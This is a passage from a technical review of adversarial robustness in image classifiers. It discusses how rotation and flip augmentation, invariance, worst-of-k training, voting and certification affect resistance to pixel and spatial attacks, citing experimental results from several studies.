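| ResNet, handwritten digits | 99.4, 99.4 | 0.20, 0.016 | 23.7, 17.8 |

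Flips and shifts made the ResNets much smoother (lower rugosity), meaning their gradients changed less from one point to the next, but did not consistently make their scores less steep. These results don't show whether the networks became harder to fool, because the distance to the boundary also depends on the gap between the scores, which the experiment did not measure. Lower rugosity could even help an attacker using PGD, which follows the gradient, because a gradient that hardly changes is a more reliable guide.

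Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) found in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* that training on shifted copies was associated with a smaller gradient. They studied fully connected networks, which have no convolutional filters, and measured the gradient of the class probabilities instead of the raw scores. The smaller gradient might therefore reflect greater confidence, because when a network gives one class a probability of 99.99%, its probabilities are almost flat even if its scores are steep. They also stress that they measured sensitivity to average changes, while an attacker looks for the worst one.

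Some researchers have tested these operations separately within adversarial training and found mixed results. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), removing rotations, shears and shifts from a larger mixture slightly raised robust accuracy, from 48.11% to 48.80%. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025), rotation was the only single operation that helped, and it helped only marginally.

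### Does the number of labels matter?

In the 2024 experiments, classical augmentation improved robustness on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many photographs per class. This hints that augmentation also helps with smaller sets. But CIFAR-100 still has 500 labelled photographs per class, far more than many users have, and the two datasets differ in difficulty as well as in photographs per class.

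Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained ordinary networks on growing subsets of handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, then enlarged the full sets with artificial images. They attacked the test images each network had classified correctly and measured the share it still got right. This share first fell and then rose as the training set grew, with the rise starting earliest for digits and latest for CIFAR-10. They suggest that a network with little data draws a simple boundary between classes, and that more data at first makes the boundary more complex and brings it closer to many images.

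If rotated and mirrored copies act like extra photographs, they might make a network trained on a small set more accurate but easier to fool. Sun and colleagues call this possibility a robustness trap, but their extra images came from a generative model, so it remains a conjecture for flips and rotations.

The early fall is also less worrying than it sounds, because the measure counts only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. Suppose a network classifies 50% of clean images correctly and an attack leaves 40% of those correct. Its robust accuracy, the share of all images it classifies correctly under attack, is 20%. If more data raises clean accuracy to 80% but lowers the share that survives the attack to 30%, robust accuracy rises to 24%.

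The later rise is harder to trust. With enough data, the share that survived the attacks approached 100%, even without adversarial training. Sun and colleagues found that the networks had become extremely confident and that their gradients had almost vanished. They regard the robustness as real because they had added no defence that could hide the gradients. But Croce and Hein showed that large scores alone can make PGD fail, so a test with AutoAttack would be needed to tell real robustness from a failed attack.

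### An explanation from flat minima

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) offers a theory of why augmentation might improve robustness. The theory builds on flat minima, which Geiping and colleagues had already linked to random augmentation.

The theory starts from the fact that a small change to the weights and a small change to the image can have the same effect on the output. If J_θ and J_x describe how the output responds to the weights and to the image, then a weight change Δ matches an image change δ when

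$$J_\theta\,\Delta = J_x\,\delta.$$

Now suppose that the augmented copies fill a ball of radius γ around each training image, and that the network has a low loss on all of them. Any sufficiently small weight change has the same effect as moving each image somewhere within its ball, where the loss is low. The loss therefore stays low when the weights change, which means that the minimum is flat. The guaranteed radius of the flat region is

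$$\gamma\,\frac{\sigma^{x}_{\min}}{\sigma^{\theta}_{\max}},$$

where σˣ_min is the network's weakest response to changes in the image and σᶿ_max its strongest response to changes in the weights. On CIFAR-100, Yoo and Yoon measured these as 0.20 and 52.56. A ball of radius 0.5 around each image then guarantees a flat region with a radius of only about 0.002.

The last step is a bound on the error when the test images differ from the training images, and flatter minima give a tighter bound. The bound may be uninformative for pixel attacks, because one of its terms measures how different the two collections of images are and can reach 1, the highest possible error rate. Attacked images practically never occur in an ordinary collection, so this term is probably close to 1.

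Their experiments support the theory only in part. They trained networks with five elaborate augmentations, including RandAugment, AugMix (which blends several altered copies of a photograph) and PixMix (which blends photographs with other pictures such as fractals). The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. Sharpness here is the average loss after small random changes to the weights, so lower values mean flatter minima:

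| Augmentation | Sharpness | Error under L2 attack, 0.5 | Error under L∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 0.52 | 70.7% | 99.6% |
| RandAugment | 0.46 | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 0.37 | 65.2% | 99.5% |

All three augmentations led to flatter minima and lower error under the L2 attack, but none helped at 8/255. Flatness did not predict the size of the gain. RandAugment had a flatter minimum than AugMix by this measure but gained much less. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, AugMix and PixMix led to flatter minima but higher error under the L2 attack.

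The L2 attack on CIFAR-10 was also rather weak. Its 20 steps of length 0.0125 add up to 0.25, half the stated budget. This probably helps explain why the network without augmentation still classified 22% of images correctly, while the 100-step attack of Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues with the same budget left almost none correctly classified.

The theory is a poor fit for rotations and flips. Flips and quarter turns give at most eight versions of a photograph, and these are isolated points, usually far apart in pixel space, so they cannot fill a ball. Small rotations do produce copies close to the original, but varying the angle traces only a curve through 3,072-dimensional pixel space. Yoo and Yoon checked their condition by measuring how far the augmented copies lie from the original. Distance alone cannot show whether the copies surround the image or lie in only a few directions, and an attacker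 can choose any direction, including those that no rotation or flip covers.

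## Does a wider range of rotation make a network easier to attack?

A wider range of rotation probably does make a network easier to attack, at least for photographs that have a right way up. In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues trained networks on images rotated by up to 180 degrees and found that wider rotation made them easier to fool with small pixel changes. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that a milder mixture of augmentations made networks harder to fool. Both findings can be true because the two studies compared different kinds of training. Kamath and colleagues also prove a theorem about the conflict between robustness to rotation and robustness to small pixel changes, but it supports less than its wording suggests.

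### An attack can turn with the image

Suppose a classifier gives the same answer for every image and its quarter turn. If brightening the top-left pixel by 8 steps fools it on some image, then brightening the top-right pixel by 8 steps fools it on the same image turned 90 degrees clockwise. The attacked copy is just the attacked original after a turn. For a transformation T and a pixel change δ,

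$$f(Tx + T\delta) = f(T(x+\delta)) = f(x+\delta).$$

A flip or quarter turn only moves pixel values, so it doesn't change the L∞ norm of an adversarial perturbation. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the maximum fooling rate, the largest share of predictions that an attack within the norm limit can change, is the same on the original and transformed images. At other angles this holds only approximately, because interpolation can lose or repeat some of the changed pixels.

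This argument compares one classifier on two sets of images, so it does not show that invariance makes a classifier easier to attack. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly invariant, yet no attack can change its prediction.

### A theorem about one designed distribution

Kamath and colleagues prove their trade-off for an artificial problem adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Each "image" has one reliable pixel at its centre and d weak pixels around it. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the centre pixel equals the label with probability p. Each weak pixel is noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a small mean of size 2/√d, whose sign depends on the label and the pixel's position.

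With 10,000 weak pixels, the mean of each is 0.02 in size. A single weak pixel predicts the label correctly only 50.8% of the time, but the sum of all 10,000, taken with the right signs, predicts it correctly 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.04 can reverse all of these means, so that the weak pixels look exactly as they would for the other label. A change of that size is far too small to reverse the centre pixel.

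Rotation in this problem keeps the centre in place and moves the weak pixels round in a cycle. In the original version by Tsipras and colleagues, the weak pixels are interchangeable, so moving them changes nothing. Kamath and colleagues give them a pattern of signs that changes considerably under rotation. They prove that, for some p close to 0.5, the best classifier for unrotated images gets at least 97% of those right but at most 85% of the rotated ones.

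Let A be robust accuracy and S spatial accuracy, here measured over random rotations from the cycle. The theorem says that

$$A \le 1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\,S.$$

For example, when p = 0.9, the centre pixel is misleading in 10% of attacked images. Each of these images is identical to a clean image of the other class whose centre pixel is correct. Such clean images make up 90% of their class, so they are nine times as common as the attacked images they match. A classifier that labels the clean images correctly must therefore mislabel the matching attacked ones.

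At this p, a spatial accuracy of 95% caps robust accuracy at 89%. A robust accuracy of 95% would cap spatial accuracy at 45%, but no classifier here can have a robust accuracy above 90%. This is because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and the same inequality applies to clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the centre pixel is perfectly invariant to rotation and reaches the 90% limit, with the same accuracy on clean, rotated and attacked images.

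The conflict appears above 90% accuracy, where a classifier must let the weak pixels override the centre, and the attacker controls the weak pixels. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 95% clean accuracy has at most 45% robust accuracy. The same cap applies to a classifier with 95% spatial accuracy, because the attacker's budget is large enough to imitate any rotated version of the weak pixels. Reliance on weak pixels therefore reduces robustness in this problem, with or without invariance. The proof does not show that real photographs resemble the designed distribution.

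The paper's *Supplementary Material* contains a version of the theorem in which the cap depends on the size of the rotation. Its most striking case combines robust accuracy near 100% with p near 0.5, which is impossible for the reason just given. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their theory and the gradual decline in their experiments.

Invariance does more harm in an earlier variant of the problem, from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019). There, a spatial attacker can hide the reliable pixel among the weak ones by moving it. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give it 49 possible positions. A classifier can ignore all 49, but it must then rely on the weak pixels. Tramèr and Boneh prove that when there are many possible positions, the average error under pixel and spatial attacks is close to 50%, no better than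 guessing. They study rotations and shifts chosen by an attacker, while Kamath and colleagues study random ones.

### Ordinary training with wide rotations

In their main experiment, Kamath and colleagues trained VGG16, an older convolutional network, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They used seven ranges of random rotation, from none to 180 degrees either way in steps of 30. Training always included random crops and left-right flips as well. The software filled empty corners with black and gave each rotated pixel the value of the nearest pixel in the original.

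They measured invariance as the share of test images whose prediction stayed the same after a random rotation, and robustness to pixel attacks as the share whose prediction stayed the same under ten-step PGD. Neither measure requires the prediction to be correct, so every network scores 100% before any rotation or attack, and a loss of clean accuracy does not by itself lower the score.

Training with a wider range of rotations made the networks more invariant to rotation but less resistant to PGD. With a budget of only 2/255, the attack changed more than half of the predictions of the network trained with rotations up to 180 degrees. The network trained with rotations up to 60 degrees was more resistant at that budget, though it was less invariant to large rotations. Random shifts had a similar effect, and so did rotations in networks with built-in rotation equivariance. The pattern also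 appeared with ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet.

The attack was fairly coarse. Each PGD step could change a pixel value by 2/255, so at a budget of 2/255 a single step could take a pixel from its original value to the limit. A finer search might have found more successful attacks, possibly in different proportions for different networks.

Kamath and colleagues also estimated how far images were from the boundary between classes, using DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the prediction. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the average distance fell as the range of rotation widened. For digits, it fell from about 5 without rotation to below 4 with rotations up to 180 degrees. This supports the PGD results because DeepFool searches differently and has no fixed limit on the size of the change, although it also relies on gradients.

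The results on digits need more caution than those on photographs. Accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3 fell from around 65% without rotation to 20% with the widest range. But Tramèr and Boneh's ordinary digit network scored 0% at the same stated budget, so the 65% may reflect a failed attack or a budget measured on rescaled pixel values. Wide rotation also makes some 6s and 9s indistinguishable.

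### Adding rotation to adversarial training

The standard budget of 8/255 becomes informative only with adversarial training, since PGD fools ordinary networks almost every time. Kamath and colleagues report these accuracies for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with spatial accuracy measured under random rotations of up to 180 degrees:

| Training | Clean | Robust, 8/255 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
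| Ordinary, no rotation | 92.89 | 0.05 | 33.99 |
| Ordinary, up to 180 degrees | 85.00 | 0.00 | 83.78 |
| Adversarial, no rotation | 80.08 | 44.88 | 33.07 |
| Adversarial, up to 180 degrees | 54.60 | 32.79 | 53.69 |

Adding rotation to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy by 12 percentage points and clean accuracy by more than 25. An image that the network already gets wrong cannot normally count as robust, so some of the loss in robust accuracy must come from the loss in clean accuracy. The share of correctly classified images that survived the attack rose from 56% without rotation (44.88% of all images out of 80.08%) to 60% with it (32.79% out of 54.60%). If that share had stayed at 56%, robust accuracy would have fallen even further, to 30.6%, so the loss of clean accuracy accounts for the entire drop.

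A higher surviving share does not prove that rotation made any particular image harder to attack. The network with rotation got fewer images right, and those may have been the easy ones. The result also depends on the training method. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that combines the ordinary loss on clean images with a penalty when an attack changes the network's output. With TRADES, the surviving share fell:

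| Data and network | Adversarial training | Clean, without and with rotation | Robust, without and with | Surviving share, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | PGD | 80.1, 54.6 | 44.9, 32.8 | 56%, 60% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | TRADES | 79.4, 62.4 | 46.9, 29.9 | 59%, 48% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 83.7, 65.3 | 47.7, 38.0 | 57%, 58% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.8, 68.2 | 50.9, 36.1 | 62%, 53% |
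| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 56.3, 41.5 | 23.3, 16.0 | 41%, 38% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 55.6, 44.8 | 27.1, 19.0 | 49%, 42% |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES with rotation ended with higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than PGD training with rotation. Part of the difference in surviving shares may therefore come from how each method balances clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell in every row, though.

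A stronger attack makes little difference to the VGG16 comparison. When Kamath and colleagues attacked the PGD-trained networks with 100 smaller PGD steps, robust accuracy fell from 45.1% to 43.3% without rotation and from 33.1% to 32.7% with it. They did not use AutoAttack.

They also describe the reverse trade-off, in which adversarial training with larger budgets makes networks less invariant to rotation. On CIFAR-10, this barely appears in spatial accuracy, which adversarial training lowered by less than one point, from 33.99% to 33.07%, although clean accuracy fell by almost 13 points.

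### Training in stages

Training a network for one kind of robustness and then the other failed to produce both when the second stage left out the training used in the first. After adversarial training, further ordinary training with wide rotation raised spatial accuracy to 83.99% but reduced robust accuracy to zero. In the reverse order, robust accuracy reached 45.80%, but spatial accuracy fell back to 33.19%, about the same as without any training on rotated images. Kamath and colleagues describe this as a version of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task erases an old one.

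Their own method, CuSP, randomly rotates each training image and then applies a PGD attack. Whenever the training schedule reduces the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), CuSP makes training harder by widening the rotation range and raising the attack budget. In one version, the range goes from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees, while the budget goes from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. The learning rate first drops after 75 of the 120 passes through the data, so the network spends most of its training on the weakest attacks.

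The table compares CuSP with other ways of combining rotation and adversarial training, again for VGG16 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | Robust, 8/255 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial with rotation throughout | 54.60 | 32.79 | 53.69 |
| Adversarial, then adversarial with rotation | 58.96 | 35.19 | 57.84 |
| Ordinary with rotation, then adversarial with rotation | 60.27 | 35.94 | 59.02 |
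| CuSP, only the budget rises | 62.17 | 33.63 | 61.07 |
| CuSP, only the rotation range widens | 58.08 | 35.57 | 55.54 |
| CuSP, both increase | 64.96 | 36.01 | 61.41 |
| Ordinary with rotation, then CuSP | 66.58 | 37.16 | 63.04 |

The last version beat the others on all three measures. Raising the budget gradually mainly improved clean and spatial accuracy, while widening the range gradually did more for robust accuracy. The best version was still almost 8 points less robust than adversarial training without rotation.

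Some of the improvement may come from the training schedule. When Kamath and colleagues changed only the timing of the learning-rate reductions, plain adversarial training with rotation improved from 54.60% to 57.48% clean accuracy and from 32.79% to 34.17% robust accuracy. CuSP also did less well on CIFAR-100. Ordinary training with rotation followed by CuSP reached 49.85% clean accuracy, compared with 41.48% for plain adversarial training with rotation, but both had about 16% robust accuracy. Adversarial training followed by adversarial training with rotation reached 20.03% robust accuracy.

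### How invariance can bring classes closer together

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple geometric reason why invariance might make a network easier to attack. The paper is about circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. Its smallest example has two classes with one image each, a white dot on grey and a black dot on grey. The grey pixels have value 0, the white dot +1 and the black dot −1.

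A linear classifier can use only the pixel at the dot's position, and an attacker then needs an L2 change of about 1 to turn the dot grey. If the dot may appear anywhere, an invariant linear classifier must give every pixel the same weight, so it uses only the total brightness. In a 32 by 32 image, the attacker can cancel the white dot's contribution by darkening each of the 1,024 pixels by 1/1,024. This is an L2 change of only 1/32, and the dot still looks white. For an image with d pixels, the necessary change shrinks from 1 to 1/√d. Singla and colleagues observed about the same distances in trained networks.

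The effect should be much smaller for flips and quarter turns. Together they (the group D4) can move a dot to at most eight places, so the same calculation gives a necessary change of 1/√8, or about 0.35. The example therefore gives more reason to worry about invariance to many shifts or angles than to the eight versions of a square image.

Shift invariance can make a network easier or harder to fool, depending on the data. Singla and colleagues compared fully connected networks with shift-invariant ones on two kinds of artificial data. With 50 unrelated random patterns per class, the average L2 change needed to fool the network was 0.113 for the fully connected network and 0.033 for the invariant one. With 50 wave patterns per class, the figures were 0.129 and 0.272. A shifted wave is a combination of waves already in its class, so shifting adds no new dimensions to the wave data. It usually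 does add dimensions to the random patterns, which can bring the two classes closer together. In a further test with fully connected networks, the distance between the classes predicted robustness better than the number of dimensions did.

Their experiments on real images fit the theory but are less conclusive. On handwritten digits, widening the padding around the image made a one-layer network more shift-invariant and less robust. On ImageNet, AlexNet was less shift-invariant and more robust than several newer networks, but those networks differ from it in many other ways. None of these studies tested whether rotation brings classes of photographs closer together for the same reason, although the shrinking distances that Kamath and colleagues measured are consistent with that explanation.

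### Why slight and wide rotations give different results

The studies by Kamath and colleagues and by Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues used different baselines. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues compared unaugmented networks with networks that received flips, crops, colour changes and slight rotations. In their CIFAR-10 rotation experiment, Kamath and colleagues added wide rotation to a baseline that already had flips and crops, which were much of the mixture that had helped in the other study. Robustness could therefore rise with mild augmentation and then fall when wide rotation is added.

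The studies also used very different angles. The 2020 experiments on mild augmentation rotated images by at most 2 degrees. When the range is 180 degrees either way, only about one training copy in 90 is within 2 degrees of upright, though all the test photographs are upright, so clean accuracy drops from 92.89% to 85.00%. When Kamath and colleagues varied rotation without shifts, the smallest range above zero was 30 degrees. They also tried 18 degrees, but only together with shifts of about 3 pixels, so the angle at which rotation alone starts to do harm is unknown.

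The way empty corners are filled after rotation may add to the difference. A rotation of 2 degrees leaves less than 2% of the frame empty, whereas random rotations of up to 180 degrees leave about 12% empty on average. Kamath and colleagues filled these areas with black. Tramèr and Boneh point out that black areas make rotated CIFAR-10 images easy to detect, so a network could learn to handle rotated and upright photographs separately. It would then have very few upright examples to learn from. A test with reflected edges instead of black corners could show whether this matters.

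The perturbation budgets overlap enough that they are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found their clearest differences at 1/255, while Kamath and colleagues highlight 2/255. Architecture is an even weaker explanation, since both groups used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The choice of measure does not explain it either. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues counted every wrong answer under attack, including images the network had misclassified beforehand. Kamath and colleagues counted changed predictions, which does not include the clean accuracy lost with wide rotation. Counting wrong answers instead would have made wide rotation look worse, and the supplement reports the same trend for accuracy.

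The combination of angle and baseline is therefore the most likely explanation, but no single experiment has tested it. Such an experiment would train one network design with no augmentation, with flips and crops, and with rotation ranges from 2 to 180 degrees, then test every version against the same strong attack. It would also need smaller training sets, because the evidence on CIFAR-10 comes from at least 40,000 labelled photographs. Images with no right way up need a separate test, because a network has to be accurate on them at every angle anyway.

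No one seems to have directly replicated or rebutted Kamath and colleagues' experiments in 2025 or 2026. The closest opposing result is about network design. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reports that layers with built-in rotation and scale equivariance improve accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks.

### When a prediction should change but does not

A pixel attack exploits a network that is too sensitive, meaning that its prediction changes when the image's true class does not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study the opposite fault, excessive invariance, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. An attacker exploits this fault by changing an image enough to alter its true class while the network's prediction stays the same. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into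 a 5, but an overly invariant network still classifies it as a 3.

They made such images from MNIST digits, some with an automated method and some by hand, and asked 40 people to label them. The changes stayed within an L∞ limit of 0.4, which is large for photographs but common for digits. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

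Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no pixel change within that budget could alter its correct prediction. On the automated images, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee was correct, but it also covered changes that made the original label wrong.

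Adversarial training produced the same fault. At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network matched human labels on 33% of the images whose label had changed, and an adversarially trained one matched them on none. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in a particular dataset and are robust to pixel changes, but do not define the class. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST, but having many of them does not make a digit an 8.

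Tramèr and colleagues reduced this fault by adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often than networks trained on pixel attacks alone, but those trained with large pixel budgets still did worse than an ordinary network. Geometric augmentation can therefore make a network less invariant to pixel changes that matter while making it more invariant to orientation.

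Training with a wide range of rotations can make a classifier too invariant to rotation. If it gives the same answer at every angle, an attacker can turn a 6 into a 9 without changing the prediction. A standard test of robust accuracy misses this error because it doesn't rotate the images and scores predictions against the original labels.

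## Does augmentation protect against rotations chosen by an attacker?

Augmentation gives some protection against chosen rotations, but much less than its results on random rotations suggest. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on randomly rotated and shifted photographs. It classified 90.9% of test photographs correctly after one random rotation and shift, but only 58.9% when an attacker could search the same range for the worst combination. Training on harder examples and voting over several copies of the test image narrow this gap.

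### Searching for a bad angle

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees on all three datasets, with shifts of up to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. They compared three ways to search this range. Grid search tries all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts. Worst-of-k search tries k random combinations and keeps the most damaging one; they set k to ten. Gradient search starts from a random combination and takes 200 steps of PGD, adjusting the angle and the shifts instead of the pixel values.

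Gradient search, the standard method for pixel attacks, was the least effective way to find damaging rotations and shifts. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 92.6% clean accuracy classified 62.7% of images correctly under gradient search, compared with 20.1% under worst-of-10 and 2.8% under grid search. A single random rotation and shift reduced accuracy to 60.9%, slightly more than 200 gradient steps did.

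Gradient search fails because the loss rises and falls many times as the angle and shift change, and the search stops at the first peak it reaches. A rotation attack has only three values to adjust (the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts), and its peaks differ greatly in height, whereas a pixel attack has thousands of values and in practice reaches peaks of about equal height from different starting points. On MNIST there are fewer peaks, but the loss is flat over large regions, where the search has no direction to follow. A rotation attack should therefore use a grid or many random tries.

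### Why random copies leave gaps

The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images, after one random rotation and shift, and under grid search:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3, 94.2, 26.0 | 92.6, 60.9, 2.8 | 76.0, 63.4, 31.4 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 99.5, 99.4, 95.8 | 90.0, 90.9, 58.9 | 66.0, 68.6, 32.9 |
| Worst of ten rotations and shifts | 99.5, 99.4, 97.3 | 91.3, 92.4, 69.2 | 76.1, 73.2, 52.8 |
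| Adversarial training on pixel attacks | 98.7, 88.0, 1.2 | 80.2, 58.3, 6.0 | not tested |

Random augmentation lowers the average loss over all rotations and shifts, but an attacker needs only one combination that the network misclassifies. Suppose a network misclassifies an image at 3% of the allowed combinations. Those failures add little to the average loss, and testing one random combination would miss them 97% of the time. An attacker who tries a grid of 775 combinations would find about 23 of them.

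The CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly transformed copies misclassified 9.1% of images in random tests, but 41.1% of images had at least one combination of rotation and shift on the grid that it got wrong. If random draws and grid points are equally likely to cause errors, the network misclassified those vulnerable images at about 22% of combinations on average. Training on a wider range, up to 40 degrees and 4 pixels, raised accuracy under grid search only from 58.9% to 61.7%.

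Random augmentation nearly eliminated the vulnerability to attacker-chosen rotations and shifts for handwritten digits, but it barely helped on ImageNet, where it also lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Against shifts alone, the augmented ImageNet network scored 45.7%, compared with 60.4% for the ordinary one. A network trained without the usual random crops scored 45.2%, so the rotations and shifts may have been a poor substitute for cropping.

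The protection also depends partly on how the software fills the corners that rotation leaves empty. A CIFAR-10 network trained with black corners scored 59.9% under a grid search that also used black corners, but 40.6% when the attack filled them with reflected edges. Training on both kinds of fill gave 57.0% and 52.6%, respectively.

Adversarial training on pixel attacks gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts, and on MNIST it made the network more vulnerable. Combining a pixel attack with a spatial one reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects. This is different from the conflict that Kamath and colleagues describe between the two kinds of robustness.

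### Training on harder copies

Worst-of-k training draws k random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{g_1,\dots,g_k} \max_{i \le k} L(\theta, g_i x, y).$$

If 3% of combinations fool the network, ten draws include at least one 26% of the time, so the network trains on its failures almost nine times as often. In the results above, this raised accuracy under grid search by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, compared with random augmentation. The ImageNet network also recovered its clean accuracy. Training took roughly six times as long as usual because the program ran the network on ten copies to choose one.

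A cheaper remedy is to penalise the network when its output changes between copies of an image. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, add such a consistency penalty to the loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(gx), f(x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 95% on an upright photograph and 55% on a rotated copy. Both predictions are correct, but the penalty pushes the probabilities together, so another rotation would have to change the prediction more to cause an error.

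Yang and colleagues used the same range of attacks and the same 775-point grid on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. These are their accuracies in per cent. In the last row, the ordinary part of the loss also uses the transformed copy:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, clean | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and small shifts | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
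| Random rotations and shifts | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Random, with penalty | 89.3 | 73.5 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
| Worst of ten | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |

Training on one random copy with the penalty gave slightly better accuracy under attack than training on the worst of ten copies without it. Drawing 20 copies instead of ten barely helped. The highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack was 78.9%, achieved by choosing the training copies with five steps of gradient search. Gradient search can therefore be useful in training, but it is a poor test of robustness. One network trained with it, but without the penalty, scored 89.9% under gradient search and 69.7% on the grid.

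These grid accuracies are somewhat too high. When Yang and colleagues tried 7,500 combinations on three of their CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy fell by a further 1.3 to 2.5 points. They also chose λ by grid accuracy on the test images, although the penalty helped over a wide range of λ values.

Yang and colleagues prove that robustness to rotation need not reduce clean accuracy if every allowed rotation preserves the label and the model is flexible enough to be invariant. The house-number results fit this theorem, since the numbers already appear at various angles and clean accuracy rose with the penalty. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell slightly. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it offers little guidance for small training sets, and both groups ran their experiments on standard full-sized datasets. The penalty does not use the label, so it could in principle also be applied to unlabelled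 images.

### Voting and turning the image back

Averaging predictions over several altered copies of an image can help a network make better use of few labels, and voting over the copies can also make an attack harder. Engstrom and colleagues classified several random copies of each test image, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of its width, and returned the most common answer. The attacker then has to find an angle where the network also misclassifies the image at most nearby angles.

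Voting raised the grid accuracy of the randomly augmented CIFAR-10 network from 58.9% to 69.7%. Accuracy reached 81.5% when voting was combined with worst-of-10 training over the wider range. The best ImageNet result was 56.5%, up from 52.8% without voting.

Voting works only if the network handles rotated images well. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, voting lowered clean accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4%. With an ordinary MNIST network, it lowered grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%, probably because voting may rotate a digit another 15 degrees after the attacker has already rotated it by 30.

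Yang and colleagues also trained a second network to estimate the attacker's rotation and shift so that software could reverse them. On CIFAR-10 this gave only 44.9% grid accuracy, because transforming a picture twice cuts off more of it. Accuracy was 83.1% when they instead rotated and shifted the original photograph by only the remaining error in the estimate, but a real defender would not have the original.

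### Proving that no rotation works

A grid search can miss an angle between grid points that causes a misclassification, so grid accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst-case rotation. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate, which is a proof that no rotation in a stated range changes the prediction.

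Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, first bound how each pixel's value changes as the image turns. Their program, Super-DeepG, samples the value at several angles and fits one straight line below the samples and another above. It then moves the lines apart far enough to enclose the values between samples too. For example, if a pixel can change by at most 40 brightness steps per degree and every angle is within 0.005 degrees of a sampled one, the pixel's value can differ from the sampled value by at most 0.2 steps.

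The program carries these limits through the network layer by layer. It certifies the image if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class. Splitting the range into short intervals, such as one degree each, makes the limits tighter.

On 100 test images from each dataset, Cohen and colleagues certified 98% of MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees, 65% of CIFAR-10 photographs for up to 10 degrees, and 18% of Tiny ImageNet photographs for up to 5 degrees. Each digit took 0.4 seconds, compared with 211 seconds for the earlier program DeepG. Results also depend heavily on the network. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* certified 69% of CIFAR-10 cases for rotations between 0 and 5 degrees, but no traffic signs. Many of the traffic-sign calculations ran out of time, and a missing certificate does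 not prove that an attack exists.

For larger networks, researchers use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, no pixel change below a certain L2 size can alter the answer. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies this at closely spaced angles, then shows that every rotated image in between differs from the nearest checked one by less than that size.

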